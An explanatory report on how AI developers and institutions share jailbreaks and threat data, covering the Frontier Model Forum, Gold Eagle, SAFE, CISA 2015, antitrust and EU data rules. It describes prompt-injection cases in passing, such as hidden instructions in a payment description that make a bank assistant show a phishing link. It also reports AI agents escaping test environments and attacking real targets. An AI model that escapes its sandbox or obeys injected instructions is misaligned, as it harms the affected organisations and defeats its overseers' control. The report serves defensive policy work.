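A jailbreak that has no complete fix is an exception to the rule on exploits. The developers of other models need the exact text to test whether it works on their own systems, and there are few such developers, so only a small group has to see it. The public can do little with the text except misuse it, but people who rely on the model deserve to know that its safeguards can fail.

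Small organisations have no staff to turn a description of an attack into a defence, so sending them more detail would add risk without protecting them. They need a ready-made defence, and a supplier can provide one without revealing the detection rule if it runs the detector on its own servers.

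## Which bodies run the sharing, and what legal protection do participants have?

A company that wants to send a working jailbreak only to the developers who need it needs a channel with known members and rules about what recipients may do with it. The channels built for AI are new, and the main ones are American.

| Channel | Who takes part | What they share | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six large AI developers | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities of leading models | In use since March 2025 |
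| CISA's AI playbook | Companies that choose to work with the agency | AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Published January 2025 |
| AI sharing centre (AI-ISAC) | Critical industries and government | Threats to AI systems | Still a plan in March 2026 |
| Gold Eagle | AI developers, infrastructure operators, federal agencies | Software vulnerabilities found by AI | Launched summer 2026 |
| SAFE | Open to the whole AI industry | Incidents and near misses | Draft proposal, August 2026 |

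### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The six companies in the Forum's pilot are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a simpler arrangement that the Forum tried before the companies signed. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on the misuse of its models, the Forum alerted researchers at the other companies. The agreement also lets members exchange material that is too sensitive to publish.

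The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, deceptive inputs and poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate leading models, including details such as who the attackers may be and how they got in. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The Forum kept the scope narrow to bring together the teams who work on these risks. A trick that steers shoppers towards a brand, like the planted memories, doesn't obviously fit within that scope, even though it worked through assistants from several makers.

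Members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. These include improving their filters, testing their own models against an attack, preparing for incidents and generating training data to close a known safety gap. They may not use a rival's account of what its new model can do to plan a competing product. This restriction is hard to enforce, because training data that teaches a model to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones also makes it a better product, and only the recipient knows what its engineers did with the data.

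Everything known about the results comes from the Frontier Model Forum itself. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum has also used the exchange to write guidance and build test sets for prompts that could be used for either research or an attack. Neither that update nor the Forum's May 2026 brief gives the number of jailbreaks exchanged, how long recipients took to block them or each member's share of the contributions. Such figures would be of little use to an attacker and would show whether some members are free riding.

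Developers outside the Forum don't receive the shared information directly, and neither do the many companies that build products on members' models. The Forum intends to start a trial with other leading AI companies and may open channels to governments later.

### CISA's playbook and the planned AI sharing centre

A company outside the Forum can report to the government. In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a guide for companies on reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems to the agency. In 2024 the agency had run two exercises in which officials and AI companies rehearsed responding to an AI security incident. The playbook gives a checklist of details to send and explains how the agency may use them, for example to analyse the attack and warn other organisations. Reporting is voluntary, and the sender can use a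 Traffic Light Protocol label to limit how widely the information is shared.

Such a channel depends on the staff who receive the information. Michael Daniel runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange threat data. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said that CISA was sending out fewer alerts and blamed cuts to federal staff and budgets.

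The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a government-led information sharing and analysis centre for AI. A centre organised around a technology instead of an industry would have one advantage in dealing with AI attacks, because a bank and a hospital may run the same model and have the same weakness. In March 2026, *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, still listed the centre among initiatives that need years of planning. Gold Eagle, which the government launched that summer, has a different job, mostly handling bugs that AI finds in ordinary software.

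### Gold Eagle

In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered a clearinghouse for AI-discovered vulnerabilities. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported the launch in mid-July. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) run the clearinghouse. AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, take part voluntarily.

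Gold Eagle takes in vulnerabilities that AI models have found, checks that they are real, removes duplicates and decides which are most urgent, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. It then informs the makers of the affected products through VINCE, Carnegie Mellon University's online platform for coordinated disclosure. It is also meant to get confirmed findings and fixes to government agencies and infrastructure operators faster. People with an ordinary bug report still use VINCE directly, and organisations under attack still use the existing incident channels.

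Removing duplicates would spare maintainers some of the work that Anthropic's searches have created. If three companies' models found the same bug in curl, its maintainers would get one report instead of three. But the larger problem is the shortage of people to write fixes, and Gold Eagle cannot write them all. Like any central store of unrepaired flaws, it would also attract attackers. Because the Department of War conducts cyberattacks, participants have to trust it not to keep the most useful findings for that purpose.

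The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) opposes the clearinghouse altogether. It argues that a government gatekeeper will be slow and will extend state control over AI companies. It prefers Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which defenders get the model and fix their own code. That argument is stronger for large companies with their own engineers than for volunteer projects, which have patched few of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Wiley Rein's alert gives no count of the vulnerabilities Gold Eagle has handled, so Gold Eagle's first results can't settle the dispute.

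### SAFE and the AI agents that attacked real targets

During the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations while being tested. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed more such cases, often weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

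On 4 August, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations convened by the chipmaker Nvidia, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes the draft. Companies would report AI incidents and near misses in confidence and promptly notify any affected organisation. Reviewers would then examine everything that contributed, including the model, its safeguards, the tools it could use and the people supervising it. SAFE could publish the lessons as tests, detection rules and recommended settings, and no single company would control its findings.

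Ordinary disclosure handles these cases badly because, as Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine, there is no patch to issue and no identifier to publish when a model finds and uses access it should not have. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. Suppose an agent at one company looks for passwords outside its test environment and finds none. Another company running the same agent with looser settings would want to know, but nothing currently requires or even encourages the first company to report it.

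SAFE's backers want it to focus on learning rather than blame, and to leave existing legal duties in place. These aims can conflict, because a company that reports a break-in confidentially must still notify the victim, who may sue. The proposal also has no rule yet on who may see the raw reports, which would contain the agents' full instructions and the layout of the victim's network. In August the group was still inviting others to help write the guidelines.

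### What the 2015 sharing law protects

Most American sharing relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called CISA 2015, which is older than the agency CISA, created in 2018. Before the law, according to CNAS, a company that reported a vulnerability risked exposing secrets to competitors, attracting an antitrust inquiry and being sued by its shareholders. In May 2000, a sharing organisation for the financial industry knew about the ILOVEYOU computer worm hours before the government did, but did not directly alert the relevant agencies.

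As an example of the law's effects, suppose the hospital with the booking chatbot reports the patient's letter, including its hidden instructions, to CISA and other hospitals.

| Protection | What it does for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Liability | Nobody can successfully sue it for sharing the report or for monitoring its own systems, if it followed the law |
| Antitrust | Competing hospitals, or competing chatbot makers, may exchange the report |
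| Public-records requests | Journalists and attackers cannot obtain the report from the government under freedom of information laws |
| Privilege | Sending the government its lawyers' analysis does not waive the confidentiality of that analysis |
| Regulation | Regulators may not use the report to take action against it |

Without the protection for monitoring, watching traffic for attacks could break wiretapping rules, as CNA notes. According to CNAS, companies get the strongest protection when they send information through the Department of Homeland Security's designated channels. But the law protects only the monitoring and the sharing, so if the hidden instructions had made the chatbot reveal other patients' records, those patients could still sue the hospital over its poor security.

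In return, the statute requires companies to review an indicator before sharing it and to remove anything that they know identifies a specific person and that is not directly related to the threat. The hospital would have to delete the patient's name and diagnosis but could leave in an attacker's email address. It would not have to test whether someone could identify the patient from what remained. AI agents can sometimes identify people from text without names, so a report can comply with the law and still expose someone.

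Government reviewers have found few privacy problems so far. *Cybersecurity* (2025), by GAO, the audit office of Congress, cites a 2023 review that found federal agencies had removed personal information before sharing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) reports that recent inspectors' reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the act. These reviews mostly covered indicators such as internet addresses and file fingerprints. Chatbot logs contain far more about people, so sharing them may cause more privacy problems.

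### Whether a jailbreak counts

The law protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", and both terms depend on its definition of a cybersecurity threat. It defines a threat as an action that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a computer system or the information in it. The definition excludes actions that only breach a consumer product's terms of service. Congress wrote it years before chatbots became common, and it fits some attacks on AI much better than others.

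| Case | How well it fits the definition |
|---|---|
| An email makes an assistant leak a company's files (EchoLeak) | Well, because an outsider steals data |
| Text in a code submission makes an AI reviewer reveal passwords | Well, for the same reason |
| A jailbreak makes a chatbot explain how to make a weapon | Doubtful, because the system works normally and the user may only have broken the terms of service |
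| A rival queries a model in bulk to train a copy | Doubtful, because each query looks like ordinary use |
| A chatbot invents a drug dose for an honest user | Badly, because nobody attacked anything |

A lawyer could argue that a jailbreak is covered because it defeats a security control. Daniel told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, but he would still like Congress to update them, particularly for distillation (the bulk copying in the table). A CNAS commentary that Daniel co-wrote says that companies are unsure which AI issues the law covers, and that the Department of Homeland Security's latest guidance, from November 2025, does not mention AI.

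Legal uncertainty probably reduces sharing. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that several experts it consulted named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders who use AI. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) says the same GAO report relays concern that companies hesitate to share information about AI tools because they don't know whether they would be liable. A cautious company lawyer who can't tell whether a jailbreak counts as an "indicator" will advise against sharing it or will want a contract first.

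Contracts provide some of the protection missing from the 2015 law. The Frontier Model Forum built its own legal arrangements, and Wiley Rein suggests that Gold Eagle's terms of participation could protect companies where the law does not. A contract can bar a group's members from suing one another or passing on secrets, but it cannot stop customers or competitors outside the group from suing.

### Two lapses and another deadline

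The 2015 sharing law had a ten-year limit and expired on 30 September 2025. Congress has since renewed it for months at a time in government funding bills.

| Period | Status of the law |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| To 30 January 2026 | In force under a short extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| To 30 September 2026 | In force under a second extension |
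| To 11 December 2026 | In force under a third extension |

Companies may still share threat data when CISA 2015 lapses, but without the law's protection for what they share during the lapse. Brown's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September But Then What* explains that the February 2026 renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry, so it protected companies that had kept sharing, though they could not have counted on this at the time.

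CNAS quotes a legislative staffer who expected threat data to fall by "maybe an 80 to 90 percent" if the law lapsed. But in October 2026 Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in the year without a long-term renewal, though the uncertainty might have put off organisations that had not yet started sharing. His account is more credible because his organisation has a strong interest in renewal. The lapses were also short, and companies could reasonably expect Congress to renew the law, so they are weak evidence of what a permanent expiry would do.

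The Internet Governance Project would let the law lapse. It points out that membership of AIS, the government's automated exchange, collapsed while the protections were in force, which suggests that something other than fear of legal consequences kept companies away. This is a good reason not to expect the law to produce sharing by itself. The protections may still be useful, though, because they also cover exchanges between private companies, which do not depend on AIS.

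Most members of Congress who work on the subject want a long renewal of CISA 2015. In July 2026 the House of Representatives passed its annual defence bill by 216 votes to 212, according to The Record's *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes*. Section 1706 of the bill would extend the law through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the section would also define AI and address AI that companies use strictly for cybersecurity. These AI provisions would help makers of AI security tools, but would not obviously settle whether a jailbreak counts as an indicator.

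Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has blocked a long-term renewal of the law. He wants to add a ban on federal officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech, after complaints about CISA's work on online misinformation under President Biden. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the law with the agency, and The Record notes that the two are not directly linked. Paul could understand the difference and still use the renewal as leverage for an unrelated demand, because nearly everyone wants it to pass.

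The law next expires on 11 December 2026. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the procedure for a bill to keep the government funded after that date. Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026) reports that this bill may also include the defence bill, whose text senators were still negotiating. As of 5 December Congress had passed neither. Another short extension seems more likely than a long one. Akin's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation* records that negotiators left the law out of the previous year's final defence bill. Prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate after winning it in the November 2026 elections, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). A Democrat will therefore replace Paul as committee chair. Before the elections,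 Roll Call reported that lawmakers could negotiate a version of the law updated for AI under a Democratic majority.

Another lapse in the law would be a problem for Gold Eagle. In a letter quoted by Federal News Network, industry associations say the administration considers the programme dependent on the law's protections. The associations were lobbying for renewal, but Wiley Rein also advises companies to check their legal position before taking part.

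### Why exchanges between rivals can look like collusion

Competition law forbids companies from agreeing on prices or on how much they will produce, and a court may infer an agreement from the information that rivals exchange. If two AI developers share information about a dangerous capability, and each learns that the other's next model will not be ready until spring, both can delay their own models without fear of losing customers. Customers then wait longer and may pay more, even though the conversation was about safety.

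The 2015 law allows competitors to exchange indicators and defensive measures, and to help one another against a threat, for cybersecurity purposes. It does not protect price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges about future competitive plans. Sending a jailbreak to another developer therefore raises little antitrust risk if the jailbreak counts as an indicator. The Frontier Model Forum's third category is riskier, because an account of what a model can do may describe an unreleased product. The closed list of permitted uses probably helps, since members can point to it if they are accused of planning together.

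Even without the statute, the US antitrust agencies have long accepted this kind of sharing. In a joint policy statement, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission distinguish technical threat data from sensitive business information such as prices and output. The Internet Governance Project cites this statement and concludes that the legal obstacles are "a myth". This goes too far, because the statement binds only the agencies, and customers and competitors can bring their own US antitrust cases and claim three times their losses.

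Chatbot subscribers filed a lawsuit in September 2026 alleging that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made an unlawful agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

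The lawsuit concerns the pace of development, which is a form of output, and not the exchange of flaws. Two developers who share a jailbreak and then decide separately how to respond are doing what the 2015 law describes. If they also agreed that neither would release a new model until both had a fix, the law's antitrust protection would not cover that agreement, because they would be limiting output together. In practice, separate decisions can easily be mistaken for an agreement. A developer that learns of a serious flaw from a rival may well delay a release on its own initiative, and a claimant would see two companies talk and then both slow down. The developers' best defence would be written records of who decided what, and when.

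An explicit antitrust exemption would remove some of this risk but could also shelter real collusion. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. Regulators could state, for example, that developers may exchange a working attack and the date of a fix but not the release date of a model.

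### Reporting duties and the willingness to share

Governments also require companies to report some incidents. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers usually have 15 days, but less time after a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, gives developers 15 days to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office.

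Under both laws the time limit starts when the company learns of the event, which can happen through a warning from a rival. Suppose that developer A tells developer B through a private exchange that criminals used a jailbreak on B's model to attack a hospital, and that a patient died. B may now have to investigate, report to an authority and face questions about its safeguards. If A had kept quiet, B might never have learned of the attack. B therefore has a reason to prefer vague warnings, and A has a reason to send them because it may one day be in B's position.

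The strength of this effect depends on what triggers the duty to report. SB 53 mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with models that deceive their developers to escape control in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe. A jailbreak that a developer found in testing would almost never qualify, so the law gives companies little reason to hide one. A duty to report every successful jailbreak would give them more reason, because every warning would create paperwork and a possible penalty. The Frontier Model Forum also objects to deadlines that assume a company already knows the cause, arguing that they produce hasty and unreliable reports. That objection would apply even if no company shared anything voluntarily.

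However, outsiders cannot check a voluntary scheme. A member of the Forum that never shared a jailbreak would look the same to the public as one that shared hundreds. The late disclosures after the summer's breakouts show that companies do hold back, and independent researchers, not the companies, revealed some of the cases. A legal duty lets an authority ask questions and punish companies that stay silent. It can also produce comparable figures, which no company has a reason to publish alone.

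The US government has tried both pressure and leniency. In October 2026 the president's AI task force warned developers to report and fix security incidents or face unspecified consequences, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. In November the task force urged agencies to limit companies' liability for such incidents for 12 months, because fear of enforcement might be stopping companies from sharing information. According to Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, the relief is meant for companies whose reasonable defences were overwhelmed by AI. It would encourage victims to come forward, but it would also weaken the incentive to keep defences up to date unless regulators still punish companies that neglected them.

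Outside auditors could check a voluntary scheme without making every report public. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety. An auditor with access to the Forum's records could confirm how many flaws each member had shared and how quickly the others had acted. The companies' agreement is also voluntary and does not mention that task.

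House Republicans have proposed a board to investigate major cyber and AI incidents. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board would look for causes and recommend changes but could not regulate, and nobody would be held liable based on its findings. Its members would vote on whether to open an investigation, so it would examine a few large incidents and leave near misses to schemes such as SAFE.

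The Congressional Research Service sees mandatory reporting and voluntary sharing as complementary. For ordinary cyberattacks, Congress passed a law in 2022 that would require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the rule implementing the law was still under White House review in November 2026. Until the rule takes effect, the United States cannot compare how much these companies share before and after reporting becomes mandatory.

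## How do cross-border data rules affect the exchange of threat data?

The American sharing law of 2015 can protect a company from lawsuits in the United States, but it does not exempt a European company from European privacy law. Suppose a criminal uses the payment trick that Blue41 tested on Bunq against a bank in Ireland. Hidden instructions in payment descriptions make the bank's AI assistant show customers a link to a fake login page. The bank wants to send its logs of the attack to an American sharing body for financial firms, which would warn its members, and to the Asian company that supplies its filter, which needs to see what the filter missed.

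### Which parts of the log are personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since May 2018, applies only to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. Names and account numbers qualify. Whether internet addresses qualify is less clear, because a website operator cannot tell from an address who was using it, but the visitor's internet provider usually can.

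In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a visitor's IP address is personal data for a website's operator if the law gives the operator a way to have the visitor identified. The German politician Patrick Breyer had sued his government for recording the IP addresses of visitors to its websites. German law seemed to provide a way to identify them, since after a cyberattack an operator could ask the authorities to get the name from the internet provider. IP addresses in attack logs are therefore the clearest case of personal data under this ruling, because an attack allows the operator to make that request.

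The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, applies the ruling in a draft published in July, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that allows them to be treated differently, even without knowing their names. Blocking an address can do this. The address of a server that a company rents may reveal nothing about any individual, but the address of a hacked home router relates to the household that owns it, and the bank often cannot tell which kind of address it has found.

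| Part of the log | Personal data? | What the bank may do |
|---|---|---|
| Web address of the fake login page | Rarely | Send it to anyone |
| Hidden instructions in the payment | Only if they mention a person | Remove the names, then send them to anyone |
| Internet address that controlled the attacker's account | Usually | Send it if the recipient needs it and the transfer rules allow |
| Customers' conversations with the assistant | Yes | Send only the passages that show the attack, on the same conditions |
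| Filter scores | Only when attached to a customer's message | Send them to the supplier alone, since attackers could use them |

Members of the American body need only the top two rows to block the fake page and search their own payments for the hidden text, so the bank can send the most urgent warning at once without meeting any of the rules below. The supplier probably needs more, because it has to find out why its filter mistook the text for ordinary banking data.

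### Security as a lawful reason to share

The bank does not need its customers' consent to share personal data about the attack. Article 6 of the GDPR also permits processing that is necessary for an organisation's legitimate interests, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh them. Recital 49, part of the law's explanatory preamble, recognises network security as such an interest, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The recital mentions public authorities, emergency response teams, network operators and security companies, but not banks, though any private organisation can rely on Article 6. In Breyer's case, the court also accepted that website operators may have a legitimate interest in keeping their sites running.

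Necessity is the harder condition to meet. The bank can easily justify sending the address behind the attacker's account, because members can search their own logs for it. Sending 2,000 complete conversations would fail the test, because no member needs to know what the bank's customers asked about their mortgages. A legitimate interest alone also does not permit sharing health data, which a customer's question about a payment to a clinic may reveal. Naming a suspect is risky too, because Article 10 lets private organisations handle data about criminal offences only where EU or national law authorises it.

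Article 45 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025, expressly allows them to exchange indicators, attack methods and security alerts within trusted communities of financial firms. An American body that admits only financial firms fits this description better than one that also admits software companies. EU firms must tell their supervisor that they have joined a sharing arrangement, and the GDPR still applies to whatever they exchange.

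### Recipients who cannot identify anyone

If the bank replaces customers' names and account numbers with codes and keeps the key, the data remain personal for the bank. *EDPS v SRB*, decided by the Court of Justice in September 2025, concerned whether such data are also personal for the recipient. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular for comments. It then sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names. Several respondents complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

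*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), summarises a ruling that pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case, because pseudonymisation may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the position of the organisation collecting it, at the time of collection. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) therefore had to tell commenters that Deloitte would receive their data, even if Deloitte could not identify any of them. The court also held that personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who express them. The case concerned the privacy law for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

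The Irish bank's privacy notice therefore has to mention information-sharing bodies and security suppliers before an attack happens, because the bank will already have collected the logs by then.

The ruling offers limited help with the two recipients because the EDPB distinguishes recipients that decide for themselves what to do with the data from those that act on the sender's behalf. In its examples, a research institute working independently on coded hospital records may judge from its own position whether they are personal data. An agency that analyses customer records for a retailer must treat them as personal because the retailer can identify the customers. If the Asian supplier examines the logs on the bank's instructions to repair the bank's filter, it resembles the agency, and the coded logs would still be personal data in its hands.

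The American sharing body resembles the institute, but its purpose is to pass information on. The EDPB considers data personal if the recipient is reasonably likely to transfer them to a third party and nobody can rule out that the third party could identify the people concerned. Members of a financial sharing body probably include banks where the same customers have accounts. A coded log that would be anonymous if the American body kept it to itself may therefore be personal data if the body shares it with its members.

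The bank also cannot rely on a clause that forbids recipients to identify anyone. According to *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026), a note from the Brussels law firm Van Bael & Bellis, such a contract carries less weight than a legal prohibition. The EDPB also warns against assuming that a recipient has no motive, and counts methods that a recipient could hire someone else to use. Data can be anonymous if identifying people would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, but this is hard to argue for long conversations because Lermen and colleagues demonstrated cheap identification.

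### Sending the log abroad

A bank needs a separate justification to send personal data outside the EU, even when it has a lawful reason to share them. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Without one, the bank normally needs an approved contract.

The decision for the United States dates from July 2023 and covers only American organisations that publicly commit to the rules of the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, lost a challenge to it in the EU's General Court in September 2025 and appealed. Only organisations regulated by the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Transportation can join the framework, which excludes banks and many non-profits. The sharing body and most of its members may therefore be ineligible.

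The bank would then sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses with the sharing body. Since a 2020 ruling in a case brought by the Austrian activist Max Schrems, it must also check whether the laws of the recipient's country would undermine the contract. This check has become easier for transfers to the United States, because the surveillance limits that Washington adopted for the Framework also protect data sent under the clauses. Onward sharing is harder, because the sharing body may generally pass the data to members outside the EU only if they accept the same clauses or another approved safeguard applies. A body with thousands of members would have to write this requirement into its membership rules, since it could not negotiate with each member during an attack.

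The rules for the supplier depend on where in Asia it is. Japan and South Korea have adequacy decisions that cover most companies, so a supplier there needs only the same contract as a supplier in the EU. Suppliers in Singapore, India or China need the standard clauses and a check of local law. That check is difficult to pass for China, where the authorities have wide powers to demand data. In 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because the company had not shown that European users' data had equivalent protection when staff in China viewed it remotely. TikTok appealed. The decision means the bank cannot avoid the rules by keeping the logs in Dublin and letting engineers in Shanghai log in.

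A supplier can avoid cross-border data rules by sending its software to the data. For example, it can give a bank a test version of a repaired filter to run on real conversations held in Ireland. The bank then sends back only the numbers of attacks caught and false alarms. This takes longer than sending the conversation log, because the supplier has to repair the filter without seeing the conversations.

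In an emergency, Article 49 permits occasional transfers without these safeguards, for instance for important reasons of public interest. Regulators interpret the exception narrowly, so it could justify sending one attacker's address during an attack, but not a daily feed.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change some of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Under the proposed wording, quoted by the National Law Review, information would not have been personal for any organisation that could not itself identify the person, even if a potential later recipient could. This would have removed the obstacle that the EDPB sees for sharing bodies, whose members may know more than the body does.

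White reported in October, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that national governments, the EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change. The Council of the EU announced the governments' position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the present definition of personal data and adds an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data count as personal, according to *Digital Rulebook* (2026) by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The same data could be personal for the bank and its suppliers but not for an independent recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. This largely restates the 2025 ruling.

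Critics expect a bigger effect. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports the view of noyb, Schrems's campaign group, that internet addresses and user numbers would regularly fall outside the GDPR, and that companies would largely decide this for themselves. Both readings could be right, because the definition would stay the same but companies wanting to treat their data as anonymous would have a specific article to cite. That would make both attack data and advertising profiles easier to share.

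The governments would also give companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach of personal data, and would require a report only when the risk to people is high. Neither change is law yet. On 24 November, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) noted that negotiations could begin only once the European Parliament had adopted its own position. EU leaders hope to finish by the end of 2027, so the bank has to follow the existing rules for now.

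### What happened to domain registration records

The best evidence of how privacy law affects investigators comes from WHOIS, the public lookup service for domain names. Until May 2018, it usually showed the name, postal address, email address and telephone number of whoever had registered a domain. Criminals often register hundreds or thousands of domains at once so that they can switch to another when one is blocked. Many reuse the same contact details, even if the details are false, so investigators could start from one phishing site and find the others before anyone used them.

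ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the domain name system, issued a Temporary Specification on 17 May 2018, about a week before the GDPR took effect. It required the companies that sell and manage domains to hide the contact details of registrants in Europe unless the registrants consented to publication, and allowed them to hide the details of all other registrants too.

In *From WHOIS to WHOWAS*, Lu, Liu and colleagues measured the GDPR's effect on WHOIS using 1.2 billion records of 267 million domains, collected in 2018 and 2019. More than 85% of the large providers hid European registrants' details at scale, and over 60% did the same for registrants elsewhere, whom the GDPR generally does not protect. They also reviewed 51 security research papers that relied on WHOIS and found that 69% needed information that was now hidden. ICANN staff and registrars told the researchers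 that the instructions had been vague and had come so late that many companies hid everything.

Interisle's *WHOIS Contact Data Availability and Registrant Classification Study* (2021) estimated how much more contact data companies hid than the GDPR required. They had used ICANN's policy to hide the contact details for 57.3% of domains, but only about 11.5% may have belonged to individuals whom the GDPR protects. Most of the difference consists of businesses, which have no GDPR rights over their details, and people outside Europe. Some of the lost visibility came from privacy services, which replace the owner's details with their own, rather than from the law. The share of domains registered through these services rose from 20.1% in 2013 to 29.2% in 2020.

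Investigators reported serious effects, including delayed investigations, in the *ICANN GDPR WHOIS Users Survey* (2018), which drew over 300 responses in the first months of GDPR. APWG and M3AAWG, two industry groups that fight phishing and online abuse, ran the survey. *ICANN, GDPR, and the WHOIS* (Weissinger, Piscitello and Wilson, 2021) repeated it for the same groups with 277 respondents.

| Effect reported in 2021 | Share of respondents |
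|---|---|
| Harder to investigate links between domains and the people behind them | 94% |
| Responses to threats take unacceptably long | Over 70% |
| Less able to detect malicious domains | About two thirds |
| Less able to detect malicious activity in general | 41% |
| The new arrangement works | 2% |

These figures measure what investigators experienced, but not how many more people became victims. The survey went to an estimated 2,500 to 4,000 people, so between 7% and 11% replied. People whose work had suffered had the most reason to reply. A quarter of the respondents were lawyers or specialists in intellectual property, who mostly wanted the data for other purposes. The groups that ran the survey were also campaigning for better access to the data. One of the survey's three leaders worked at Interisle, so the two studies are not fully independent.

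*90 Days of GDPR* (2018), by the security firm Recorded Future, found no increase in spam three months after the regulation took effect, and fewer new registrations in the parts of the domain system that spammers prefer. Addis (2018), in *Factual studies starting to shoot down the "going dark" panic*, replied to colleagues working on ICANN's policy that the study counted only spam that filters had detected, so the count would fall if detection got worse, even as more spam got through. Addis also pointed out that people analyse domain registration records and dismantle criminal networks by hand. Three months was therefore probably too short to see the effect of losing those records, and the study is weak evidence for or against harm.

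Later researchers have partly worked around the gaps. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025), a study of phishing domains, reports that WHOIS and its successor supplied registration dates for 62.4% of the domains, and that archived lists and other technical records raised that share considerably. These sources can date a domain but cannot show that the same person registered many others.

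#### The case for hiding the records

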